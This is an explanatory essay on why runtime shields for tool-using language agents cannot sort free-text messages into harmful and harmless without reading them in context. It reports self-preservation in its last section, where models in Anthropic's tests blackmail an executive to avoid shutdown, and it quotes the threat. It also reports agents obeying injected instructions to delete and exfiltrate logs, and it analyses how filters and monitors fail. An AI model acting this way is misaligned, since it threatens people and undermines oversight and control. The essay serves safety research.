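# Why free-text outputs of language agents resist finite semantic abstraction

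## How a shield works and what it needs from a message

A language agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, move a file or send an email. A shield is a program between the agent and its tools that checks each proposed action against a safety rule and blocks the action if the rule forbids it. Engineers have built shields for water tanks, grid worlds and file systems, and in many of these cases they can prove a guarantee about which actions get through. The proof requires someone to first sort everything the agent could do into finitely many kinds. Emails, posts and chat messages are hard to sort this way, because a message can threaten, defame or mislead through its meaning alone.

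A shield works from a finite list. An agent can write more different emails than any list could hold, but the shield only needs to sort them into two kinds, harmful and harmless. Once a rule defines harm, every possible message belongs to exactly one kind, so the sorting always exists in principle, and a shield over these two kinds would be as simple as a shield can be. The difficulty is computing which kind a message belongs to just before the agent sends it. For some rules, provably no program can do this correctly in every case. Many others require a person or a model that can understand the text.

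### Agents, tool calls and injected instructions

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the working description of a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, to use a tool the model only emits a structured request, the tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. Code outside the model carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then produces either another request or a final answer.

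A tool call for sending a message might have the form send_message(recipient, channel, body). The recipient is an address that a program can look up in a directory, and the channel is one of a few options. The body is free text of any length. The model only makes requests, so a shield can sit between a request and its execution.

Prompt injection is text in emails, web pages or other material an agent reads that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent follows them by collecting sensitive messages from the inbox and forwarding them to the attacker. The Forum's brief also counts attacks that a user types in directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022.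 Developers join their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, and current language models enforce no security boundary between the two. A shield's design therefore can't depend on the agent behaving well, because one malicious email may lead even a previously well-behaved agent to propose sending the inbox to a stranger.

### From a safety rule to a decision

Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) proposed attaching a small component to a circuit design too complex to verify in full. The component would monitor the design's inputs and outputs and correct an output only when necessary, changing it as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem et al., 2017) applied shields to software agents that learn by trial and error.

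A shield can only enforce a safety rule, in the technical sense that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. One example is "The tank must never run dry." The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety rule, because the confirmation could always still come later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses this payment rule to show the limit of checking actions in advance. Nobody can retract the payment once it has gone out, and blocking it would also stop an agent that was about to confirm.

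Engineers write a safety rule down as a finite automaton, which has five parts:

- a finite set of states *Q*
- a starting state *q*₀
- a finite alphabet Σ, whose members, the letters, are kinds of action or event
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each state and letter
- a set *F* of safe states

A history obeys the rule if the automaton, fed that history letter by letter, never leaves *F*.

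One of Ray's own examples makes a very small automaton: after the user revokes access, send nothing further. Three letters suffice (send, revoke, other), and three states (open, revoked, violated), of which the first two are safe. The letter "revoke" moves the automaton from open to revoked. The letter "send" leaves it in the open state, but moves it from revoked to violated, and there is no way back from violated. With this automaton in hand, the shield's work at each step is short:

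1. The agent proposes a tool call, say an email to a supplier.
2. The shield works out the letter of that call, here "send".
3. It looks up δ(current state, send).
4. If the result is a safe state, the call goes ahead and the shield updates its state. If not, the shield blocks the call and the state stays as it was.

So a shield can allow a tool call and block the same call an hour later. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) give a fuller example in *MENTOR*, with a language agent that books business trips under a written company manual. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights shorter than 500 km, and allows business class only when there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The agent first tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago without checking the distance, so the shield blocks the call and suggests the check. The check returns 700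 km, which means flights are allowed. The agent then tries to book business class without an urgent reason, and the shield blocks that too. The shield then allows an economy booking.

A shield sometimes has to look more than one step ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that instant, but the tank may need to hold 101 litres three seconds later. Their shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres.

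To find such limits, the method sets up a game on the combined states of the rule's automaton and a coarse model of the tank. One player represents the tank and picks any water level the model allows. The other picks the valve setting. An algorithm finds and removes every state from which the tank's player could force an overflow or a dry tank. The shield then allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in the remaining states. The whole game for the tank has 602 states. It is solved in advance, so at run time the shield only has to track the current state and look up the allowed actions.

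### Sound, permissive and exact

A shield is sound if it lets no harmful action through, permissive if it blocks no harmless action, and exact if it is both. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a shield can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by blocking nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is exact relative to the model of the environment. It disables an action only if, under that model, a violation could follow. Terms vary between papers. Ray, for instance, calls a permissive shield "transparent".

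Even without free text, no shield can in general be both safe and as permissive as possible when the safety rule tolerates some probability of harm. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, and show that classical shields, which tolerate no risk, can be both. Their proof uses a small example. A coin toss sends the system to one of two places, each with a risky action that leads to disaster and a harmless alternative, and the rule allows disaster with probability at most one half. An agent can take the risky action in one place and stay within the rule, but if it would do so in both, disaster is certain. In either place, the shield has no record of what the agent would have done in the other. If it permits the risky action in both places, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either place, it interferes with an agent that takes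 the risk only there and so keeps to the rule.

### Letters and the function that assigns them

An automaton takes letters as input, but an agent produces tool calls, so an abstraction function assigns each concrete action, with its circumstances, to one letter of the alphabet. All of the shield's guarantees depend on that assignment being correct.

In the water tank, a similar function uses two comparisons to sort the infinitely many possible levels into three labels: below 1 litre, between 1 and 99, and above 99. The infinite range of levels is not a problem there because the labels follow from a number that a gauge supplies. In the grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the user writes this translation as a Python function, which in the simplest case copies the agent's coordinates into the model. Pranger and Könighofer report that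 building the abstract model can still take considerable effort and expertise.

Many tool calls are nearly as tractable as a water level. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates for language agents that are plain functions of the tool's name, its arguments and the state of a database. They return "allow" or "reject" without consulting any model. Whether a booking is eligible for cancellation is the sort of question such a gate can settle from the records. (These gates let the call through if the check itself crashes, a choice that favours permissiveness over soundness.)

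A letter is mixed if it covers both harmful and harmless actions. A shield decides letter by letter, so it can't separate the actions under a mixed letter. Blocking the letter also blocks harmless actions, which makes the shield less permissive, and allowing it lets harmful actions through, which makes the shield unsound. The shield can therefore be exact only if no letter is mixed in any state the agent can reach. In that case, it is exact when it blocks the harmful letters and allows the others.

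A related condition appears in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), which builds shields on a finite abstraction of a possibly infinite system. Its soundness proof holds for any such abstraction that meets the paper's risk limit. Its proof that the shield reduces the agent's performance little or not at all also requires each abstract history to correspond to a single concrete one. Otherwise, a good and safe strategy may call for different actions in situations that the abstraction treats as the same, and the shield may be unable to certify it. A coarse abstraction can therefore be sound and still lead the shield to block harmless actions.

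Assigning letters to free text takes more than a lookup. Another of Ray's example rules forbids sending an email whose body contains personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. A program can check the list, but deciding whether the body contains personal data is a semantic judgment, which depends on what the text means in its circumstances. Ray leaves this decision to a judge, a person or model that supplies the answer to the shield and can err. In Ray's theory, exact enforcement of such a rule assumes an oracle, an imagined source of answers that are always correct.

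Anand and colleagues face the same problem with their travel tools, which return some results as prose. A language model reads each of these results and gives it a label from a small vocabulary, or no label. They acknowledge that this introduces variability into a shield whose other run-time checks are deterministic. They offer nothing comparable for text that the agent writes to people. Their shield acts only on tool calls and "cannot ensure correctness" of natural-language outputs, and they say that it does not apply to settings that require interaction with humans.

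### A working shield for language agents

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) shows most clearly what the method can do when letters are easy to compute. An agent's transcript, which contains every prompt, call and reply so far, grows without limit. Baheri and Wei replace it with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses for the application. They group the agent's actions into a finite set of tool-call types, one of which, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the episode safely. The shield is a table that lists the types of call it permits for each combination of facts, always including HALT.

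They tested this in a file-system sandbox. The facts were whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. The tools were read, chmod (which changes file permissions), write, delete, send and HALT. The agent could cause harm by opening up the production directory before getting confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then calling send.

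The shield came from 4,000 logged episodes of a scripted agent that never did either of these things. The method treats any action that the logs don't cover as maximally uncertain, and blocks it if it could lead to harm. A rival shield built from the same logs made no allowance for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities, so it gave the unseen hazards probability zero. It certified zero risk, and an adversarial controller then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade only about four of the 96 combinations of state and action (4.2%).

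The main test ran seven controllers behind this one shield: the scripted agent, and three Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of them, the first file the agent read contained a hidden prompt injection with instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended unsafely, so the average unsafe rate is below 0.29% at 95% confidence.

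The shield either had little effect on task success or improved it. Without the shield, the 7-billion-parameter model at its less random setting followed the injected instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. The shield stopped all of these attacks by blocking the injected deletes, and the model's success rate on its real task stayed at 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a blocked call it went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

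The researchers tested small models against one kind of attack in a sandbox they built themselves, so I would not rely on the count of zero alone.

 The theorem behind it carries more weight. With a chosen confidence over the logs, any controller that stays within the shield, including a model nobody has trained yet, reaches an unsafe state within the task with a probability no higher than the certified bound. That holds on five assumptions:

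- Given the current facts and the type of action, the rest of the transcript adds no information about what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so a system that enters an unsafe state stays there.
- HALT is always available and always safe.
- The outcome of an action depends on the state and the action type, whichever controller issued it.
- Engineers know every state that each action could lead to, though not the probabilities.

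The assumption about the transcript is the most vulnerable, since it fails if the engineer leaves out a fact that matters. Baheri and Wei checked it against their logs. When they deliberately deleted the confirmation fact, 4 of the 7 combinations with enough data to test showed the defect. They acknowledge that such a test can show that a choice of facts is inadequate but can't prove that it is sufficient.

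The assumption about outcomes matters most for messages. A file system responds to "delete" the same way whoever issues it, provided that the action type or the facts record every argument that affects the outcome, such as the path. In the sandbox, "send" is a single action type, and the rule concerns only whether a send follows a destructive call, so an email containing a threat gets the same letter as one containing meeting minutes. That is reasonable for guarding files. For an agent that writes to people, the argument that affects the outcome is the message body, and extending the guarantee would require a new fact such as "the agent has sent a threat". The theorem would still hold, but somebody would have to compute that fact from the text.

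### An invented office

In an invented example, an office agent sends 1,040 messages in a month. Of these, 44 are harmful, and 40 of the harmful ones go to strangers whom nobody in the office had named. Prompt injection causes all 40.

| Letter | Messages | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a colleague | 700 | 2 | 698 |
| To a known customer | 250 | 1 | 249 |
| Public post | 50 | 1 | 49 |
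| To a stranger nobody named | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,040 | 44 | 996 |

The abstraction function here is content-blind, meaning that it uses the recipient and the channel but not the message's text. Time of day and volume would also count as content-blind. The function needs only an address book and a list of the people whom users have asked the agent to contact. Blocking the letter for unnamed strangers stops 40 of the 44 harmful messages and none of the harmless ones, which is a very good result for a rule that a programmer could write in an afternoon. *NOMOS* (2026), a compiler that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reports measurements of similar rules.

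The invented figures make the rule look better than it is. A real office sometimes has good reason to write to somebody new. The Frontier Model Forum includes approved recipients among its suggested limits, but warns that such restrictions may make an agent less usable. An attacker might also get the agent to write to a colleague.

Each of the other three letters covers both harmful and harmless messages. Blocking public posts would stop one more harmful message but also 49 harmless ones. Blocking mail to customers would stop another harmful message and 249 harmless ones, and blocking mail to colleagues would stop the last two and 698 harmless ones. A sound shield over this alphabet has to block all three. It therefore blocks 1,000 further messages to stop 4 harmful ones, and the other 996 are all the harmless messages the agent sent. A permissive shield lets the 4 through. They may be the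 worst of the 44 harmful messages, since a count gives blackmail the same weight as leaked small talk.

Adding letters helps only if the new letters separate harmful messages from harmless ones. The office could split "to a colleague" by department, hour and length until each of the 700 messages had its own letter. No letter would then cover both harmful and harmless messages from that month, but the next message would arrive under a letter with no history, so the shield would have no basis for a decision about it. The two harmful notes to colleagues may share their recipient, channel and hour with dozens of harmless ones, in which case telling them apart requires reading them.

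## What can be proved about sorting messages into harmful and harmless

Four harmful messages in the invented office fell under letters that also covered harmless ones. Adding more letters of the same sort would not have fixed this, and a short proof shows why. The proof assumes almost nothing about harm or computers. A similar proof covers a shield that reads the text but has no information about the situation. A further limit, from the theory of computation, applies even to a shield that has all the relevant information. Proving this limit requires much stronger assumptions, which ordinary emails mostly don't meet.

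### Sorting without reading the text

A message can be represented as a pair (*m*, *b*), where *b* is the body and *m* is everything else the shield has on record: recipient, channel, time, volume and the agent's earlier calls. A content-blind abstraction function *f* ignores the body, so *f*(*m*, *b*) = *f*(*m*, *b*′) for any two bodies *b* and *b*′.

Now suppose that for a single *m* there is one harmful body *b* and one harmless body *b*′. No shield built on *f* is then exact:

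1. Since *f* ignores the body, it gives both messages the same letter.
2. The earlier calls are the same in both cases, so the rule's automaton is in the same state.
3. The letter is therefore mixed in that state, and whatever the shield decides is wrong for one of the two messages.

The proof does not depend on the number of letters or on computing power. Even if an office gave every combination of recipient, channel and second of the day its own letter, the two messages would still share one. Deciding at random does not help either. If the shield blocks the shared letter with probability *p*, it wrongly blocks the harmless message with probability *p* and wrongly passes the harmful one with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

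Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a more general version in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. Given any finite list of yes-or-no tests, some combination of them using AND, OR and NOT picks out exactly the permitted items if and only if no permitted item gets the same answers as a forbidden one on every test. With *k* tests there are at most 2^*k* patterns of answers, or about a million for twenty tests. Even with that many patterns, no combination of the tests can separate a threat from a greeting if both produce the same one.

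In Pérez-Acle's illustration, each test checks whether a whole number is at least as large as some cutoff. No formula with finitely many cutoffs can pick out the even numbers, because it gives the same result for every number above its largest cutoff. Adding one parity test is enough. Splitting the office's mail by department or hour is like adding cutoffs, whereas a useful extra test would have to depend on the message body.

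The same kind of proof works when the missing information is something other than the text. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent repairing a failed software release. The agent may select unreviewed code and may route live traffic, but it must not route live traffic to unreviewed code until it has recorded a review. A checker that looks only at the current action gets the same input, "route live traffic", whether or not the review took place, so it can't be both safe and permissive. Storing one fact, whether the review was done, is enough to distinguish the two histories. For an email, the stored fact would have to describe what the body means, which a record of recipients and times doesn't contain.

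The number of errors a content-blind shield must make depends on the traffic. Under each letter, it must misclassify either all the harmful messages or all the harmless ones, so the fewest errors it can make is the smaller of the two counts. For the office's four letters, the minimum is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4 errors in 1,040 messages, so an inexact shield can have an error rate of only about 0.4%.

Exactness may be too much to ask, since an agent could do its job without being free to send every harmless message. Pérez-Acle's weaker standard allows for this. The gatekeeper needs a list that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden, and the list may include or omit any other permitted item. The content-blind argument still holds with one adjustment. If the same *m* admits both a harmful body and a body that the agent must be able to send, no content-blind shield meets even the weaker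 standard. For example, an assistant that must be able to answer its user's customers faces this problem with every customer.

An agent that may write free text to a permitted reader can write both a greeting and a threat, so the premise that both harmless and harmful message bodies are possible holds in that case. It fails in some others. A channel that carries only a few fixed texts may admit no harmful body, and a rule may forbid any contact with a certain address, which makes every body sent there harmful.

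### Sorting by the text alone

A shield that reads only the body has the opposite problem. If a body *b* is harmful in one situation and harmless in another, any function *g* of the body has the same value *g*(*b*) in both, so a shield that relies on *g* alone is wrong in one of them. For example, "I know where you live" is useful to a friend who is about to send directions, but frightening to a witness in a criminal trial.

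Privacy gives many such pairs. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes a transfer of information in terms of the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. Whether the transfer is appropriate depends on the setting, including what the participants are doing and in what role. In one of its scenarios, a shopper asks for somebody's home address during a conversation about laptops. Withholding the address is appropriate, even if the shopper works for a courier firm, because nobody is arranging a delivery. Sharing it is appropriate when the person asking has a role and a task that call for it. The address is the same string in each case, and in the courier's case even the text and the recipient's occupation together don't determine whether sharing it is appropriate.

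Li and Zhao (2026), by contrast, write in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that "Content harm is a function of the output alone". Their examples are toxicity, defamation, leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing, and they argue that disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. The claim is most plausible for instructions, since a working recipe for a weapon is dangerous to send to almost anyone. It is much less plausible for defamation and leaked secrets. "The treasurer was convicted of fraud" is defamatory only if it is false, and a password is a leaked secret only if it reaches somebody who should not have it.

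Li and Zhao's account of actions supports the text-only argument. In their view, the harm of an action depends on how much authority the user granted and on whether the instruction came from the user or from injected text. A call that deletes user 7731 is the same string whether or not anybody authorised the deletion, so no function of the string can distinguish the two cases. An agent's email is both a text and an action, so even if Li and Zhao were right about pure content, a shield for email would need information about who asked for the message and who will receive it.

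A shield can use the body, the recipient and the history together, which separates many of the pairs. But if two cases match in everything the shield receives and differ in harm, the proof still applies, and the shield gets one of them wrong. For example, an email to a supplier may accuse a former employee of theft when even a careful human reader couldn't tell from the office's records whether the accusation is true.

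### When no program can apply the rule

Even if a text alone determines whether it is harmful, there may be no program that can always work out the answer. A rule for sorting texts is decidable if some program stops with the correct answer for every text. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that some well-defined questions have no such program. The standard example is the halting problem, since no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

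Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply this to language models. Their model of the situation has three parts:

- A generator is a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into an output. It is full if every finite string is the output for some prompt and seed.
- A policy is a fixed set *B* of forbidden strings. All other strings are permitted.
- A guard is a program that receives the prompt and the output and either blocks the output or passes it.

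A guard is thus a shield for text. By their Theorem 1, an exact guard exists for a full generator if and only if *B* is decidable. If *B* is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. A sound guard must block infinitely many harmless strings, and a permissive one must let infinitely many forbidden strings through.

One direction of the proof is immediate, since a program that decides *B* can serve as the guard. The other direction turns an exact guard into a program that decides *B*. The one complication is that a guard receives a prompt as well as a text, and only has to be right about texts which that prompt can produce. So, to find out whether a string *w* is forbidden:

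1. Run the generator on one pair of prompt and seed after another until it outputs *w*. Because the generator is full, this search always ends.
2. Give the guard that prompt together with *w*.
3. Read off the verdict, which is correct because the guard is exact.

If *B* is undecidable, a guard must make infinitely many errors on the strings and prompts that this search finds. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of the exceptions to the guard and reverse its verdict on each, and the repaired program would decide *B*. A sound guard never passes a forbidden string, so it must block infinitely many permitted strings.

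The theorem covers any guard that is a program, including another language model, so a better guard does not avoid it. Amer and colleagues also show that a randomized guard is wrong with probability at least one half on some output. They prove separately that if the forbidden set is infinite, even if it is decidable, no program can determine for every guard, from its code, whether it is sound. Engineers can still prove that particular guards are sound.

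### Banned words, running programs and delivered texts

What can be proved depends on which rules are decidable. The easiest case is a list of banned phrases, which Amer and colleagues treat as a regular language, meaning a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton reads the message one character at a time and classifies it in as many steps as it has characters. The same kind of machine tracks a shield's rule, but here the input symbols are actual characters. The automaton can also take some context into account, for example by flagging a word only when a certain other word doesn't immediately follow it.

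A keyword filter is therefore exact only for the rule "no message contains these phrases". If an office uses that rule in place of "no message threatens anybody", the filter blocks a note about a bomb disposal course and passes a threat in polite language. The theorem does not show how closely the two rules match.

Sorting messages by truth is harder. Amer and colleagues consider rules that forbid every false sentence of arithmetic and allow every true one. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no such rule is decidable. However, if the sentences can use addition but not multiplication, truth is decidable.

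For programs, the central result is Rice's theorem (1953). Amer and colleagues prove a version for rules that forbid some programs and permit others based only on the actions the programs perform. Every such rule is undecidable. The proof turns any program into a new one that first runs the original without any visible effect and then, if the original stops, performs a forbidden action. The new program is harmful exactly if the original stops, so a method that always identified harmful programs would also solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a few lines of code that search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes and perform a forbidden action if they find it. The code is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it means proving the conjecture. Restrictions can make such questions decidable. If every program comes with a known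 limit on its running time, for example, a checker can run it to the end.

These results concern verdicts made before a program runs, which a monitor that watches the program run doesn't need. If the rule names certain actions as harmful, the monitor can stop the program just before it takes one. Amer and colleagues prove that this monitor is exact, provided that it observes every action and can stop each one. A monitor that controls the "delete" command can therefore handle the same program text that defeats every guard.

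A monitor can detect that an agent is about to send an email and stop it. But when the rule concerns what the email says, the monitor has to classify the text before delivery, which is the same problem the guard has. Amer and colleagues prove this by showing that the sequence "write *w*, then deliver it" breaks the rule exactly when *w* is a forbidden string. So if no program can decide which strings are forbidden, no monitor can block all the deliveries that break the rule and allow all the others.

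If a message can do harm only by causing a later action, and a monitor controls that action, the monitor can block the action instead of judging the message. For example, it can block the payment that a fraudulent request to accounting software would trigger. A threat, however, does its harm when somebody reads it, so blocking later tool calls cannot prevent that harm.

Amer and colleagues prove an undecidability result about messages that lead a reader to do harm, but it assumes an idealised recipient who carries out any program written into a message, without mistakes and without limits on time or memory. No real person is like that, and they write that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion". They add that an agent that reads documents and can fall for prompt injection isn't such a recipient either.

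### Encoded text and fast filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed slurs, from semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. They apply Rice's theorem to outputs that describe programs and conclude that no filter can reliably identify the permissible ones. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real inputs, outputs and memories are finite.

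They therefore offer another argument, which works for texts of limited length. A text in code is as harmful as the plain text if its recipient can decode it. Suppose the model can apply any code a user describes, and the filter has no information about which codes the recipient knows. Any innocent-looking output might then stand for a forbidden one. A filter that must catch every such case has to treat all outputs alike, so it either permits everything or forbids everything.

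This is the text-only argument in an extreme form, because the same string has different meanings for different readers. Its assumptions are strong, however. Glukhov and colleagues themselves note that a model may not be able to carry out every code correctly, though tools that run programs could help it do so. The argument also counts a text as forbidden merely because its recipient *may* know a way to decode it. That standard suits a provider who faces users set on extracting banned material. An office assistant that confirms a lunch appointment with a client has no such partner, and nobody would call the confirmation harmful because a code could exist in which it means something else. (Amer and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the forbidden set as fixed, whoever the reader is.)

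Even where an exact filter exists, it may be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (ICLR 2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof relies on a standard type of assumption in cryptography, that certain puzzles take a long time to solve however clever the solver is. They think it is realistic to assume the filter is much faster than the model, because someone who had a filter as powerful as the model could use it in the model's place, and would then have to align the filter.

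A companion result concerns filtering outputs, which is closer to what a shield does. For every model, there is a second model of about the same speed and a standard of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs about prompt filtering may behave in contrived ways. They also note that an output filter is trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. Their example of a hard case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain groups of clients.

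They conclude from these results that no filter outside the model can make it safe, but the theorems show only that some models and some standards of harm defeat every fast filter. The theorems don't show that a given model's emails, judged by a standard people actually use, are among the hard cases. The comment about easy cases seems more relevant to most threats and insults, because a reader who knows the situation recognises them quickly.

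### Messages of limited length

Theorem 1 assumes that the model can emit every finite string, which no deployed model can do because each has a maximum output length. Amer and colleagues weaken this assumption somewhat by showing that the model need only be able to emit the strings that instances of the halting problem translate into. There are infinitely many of these strings, so a model with a length limit can't emit them all either.

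The conclusion changes if messages have a fixed maximum length, because an exact guard then exists for any rule about which messages are harmful. For example, there are 100^280, or 10^560, possible messages of exactly 280 characters written with 100 different symbols. Because this number is finite, a finite table can list all the harmful messages, and a program that looks up each message in the table is an exact guard.

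This is a real objection to using Theorem 1 against deployed systems, but it is of little practical use to an engineer. The table would have more entries than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could store it. Filling it in would also require deciding whether each entry is harmful, which is the original problem. Amer and colleagues prove that this second difficulty is general. If a rule is undecidable, no single procedure can produce the correct guard for every length limit. Such a procedure would make the rule decidable, because anyone could check whether a string is forbidden by producing the guard for its length and running it.

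A *short* exact guard may still exist for a particular limit and rule. The table is only the crudest way to write the guard down, and a rule such as "no listed slurs" needs far fewer than 10^560 entries. Amer and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't rule out any given bounded guard or imply that it would require a lot of resources.

For programs, Pérez-Acle also shows how much time checking can take. A rule that covers only a program's first *T* steps is decidable, because a checker can run the program for *T* steps and see whether it breaks the rule. But for some programs, an always-correct checker needs nearly *T* steps. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within *T* steps, its verdict is wrong. A machine with *m* bits of memory can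 pass through 2^*m* states, so the time an always-correct checker needs can grow exponentially with *m*.

This lower bound doesn't carry over to emails. The program in the proof defeats the checker by running and reacting to the verdict. An email doesn't run, so its content can't change in response to the shield's decision. An agent that learns which drafts the shield blocks can rewrite them, but the proof doesn't cover this.

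### Average errors and errors that an attacker picks

A guard could make infinitely many errors, all on strings that nobody will ever send. Amer and colleagues use a simple construction to show that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. For any probability distribution over outputs and any tolerance, say 1%, some finite list of strings makes up more than 99% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted strings on that list and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks a permitted output less than 1% of the time.

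As with the giant table, proving that such a list exists is easier than building it. If the rule is undecidable, no single procedure can label every such list correctly. People also rarely write the same email twice, so a list that covered 99% of future mail would be far too long to compile. The construction shows only that a very accurate guard is mathematically possible, and the accuracy of a real one has to be measured.

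Pérez-Acle ran such a measurement on 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long. About 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for only 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs that were 24 instructions long. Running for 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole set, and running for 128 or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the hard cases are adversarial and rarely occur among typical programs. Random instructions are a poor model of what an agent writes, so the percentages themselves don't transfer to agents.

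The distinction between typical and adversarial cases matters for agents because prompt injection lets an attacker influence what they send. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss from such attacks. If an attacker is behind a share α of all uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. With invented figures of one use in a thousand, a success rate of one half and a loss of $100,000, the bound is $50 per use. Excellent average performance on ordinary messages doesn't reduce this figure, since the attacker picks the messages on which the guard fails. The bound also holds for decidable rules, so it doesn't depend on undecidability.

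### Which argument matters for ordinary emails

For ordinary emails, the content-blind argument is the main one. It applies whenever a harmful and a harmless message body could go to the same person by the same channel at the same moment. Any inbox that accepts free text meets that condition, and neither a length limit nor a faster computer changes this.

The decidability results require a precisely defined set of forbidden strings and a proof that no program decides it. Amer and colleagues take the policy as given and leave open how to specify it, and none of the papers defines such a set for threats, insults or manipulation. A ban on all false statements would be undecidable because it would cover arithmetic, but an agent that lies to a customer is more likely to lie about a delivery date. A shield that misses that lie probably has no access to the shipping records or has misread the sentence.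 Undecidability matters more when a message contains code, or instructions that other software will execute, though a monitor can often stop the resulting actions one by one.

An exact shield must read the message, by the content-blind argument, and must also know the situation, by the text-only argument. Neither argument implies that a well-informed reader must fail. An exact rule for ordinary email therefore depends on a semantic judgment, which Ray leaves to a fallible judge.

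## Threats and the blackmail email in Anthropic's tests

In the invented office, two of the 700 messages to colleagues were harmful. Tests that Anthropic published in 2025 include an example of such a message. A language agent in a simulated company emailed an executive and threatened to reveal a secret unless he cancelled a decision. Because the agent used an ordinary email tool to write to a colleague, a content-blind shield would have given the email the same letter as routine office mail.

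### The test and its results

Anthropic's researchers gave each model access to the email of a fictional company. The model could learn from the messages that the company would shut it down at five o'clock that day and that the executive behind the shutdown was having an affair. GB News' *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* quotes one of the emails that followed. If the executive proceeded, his wife, his boss and the board would receive "detailed documentation of your extramarital activities". The email continued, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

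The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives figures for five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The results show that models from several developers could compose a threat from what they found in an inbox and send it. The percentages don't estimate how often an office agent would blackmail anyone, because the scenario deliberately left the models a choice between failing and doing harm, and the researchers pointed out that real deployments usually offer other options.

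According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning that it never blackmails. In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute earlier models' blackmail to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. They think the model took the test prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act.

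They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a similar temptation. This reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over the blackmail test and two others. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user on the user's own ethical dilemma worked equally well with a small fraction of the data.

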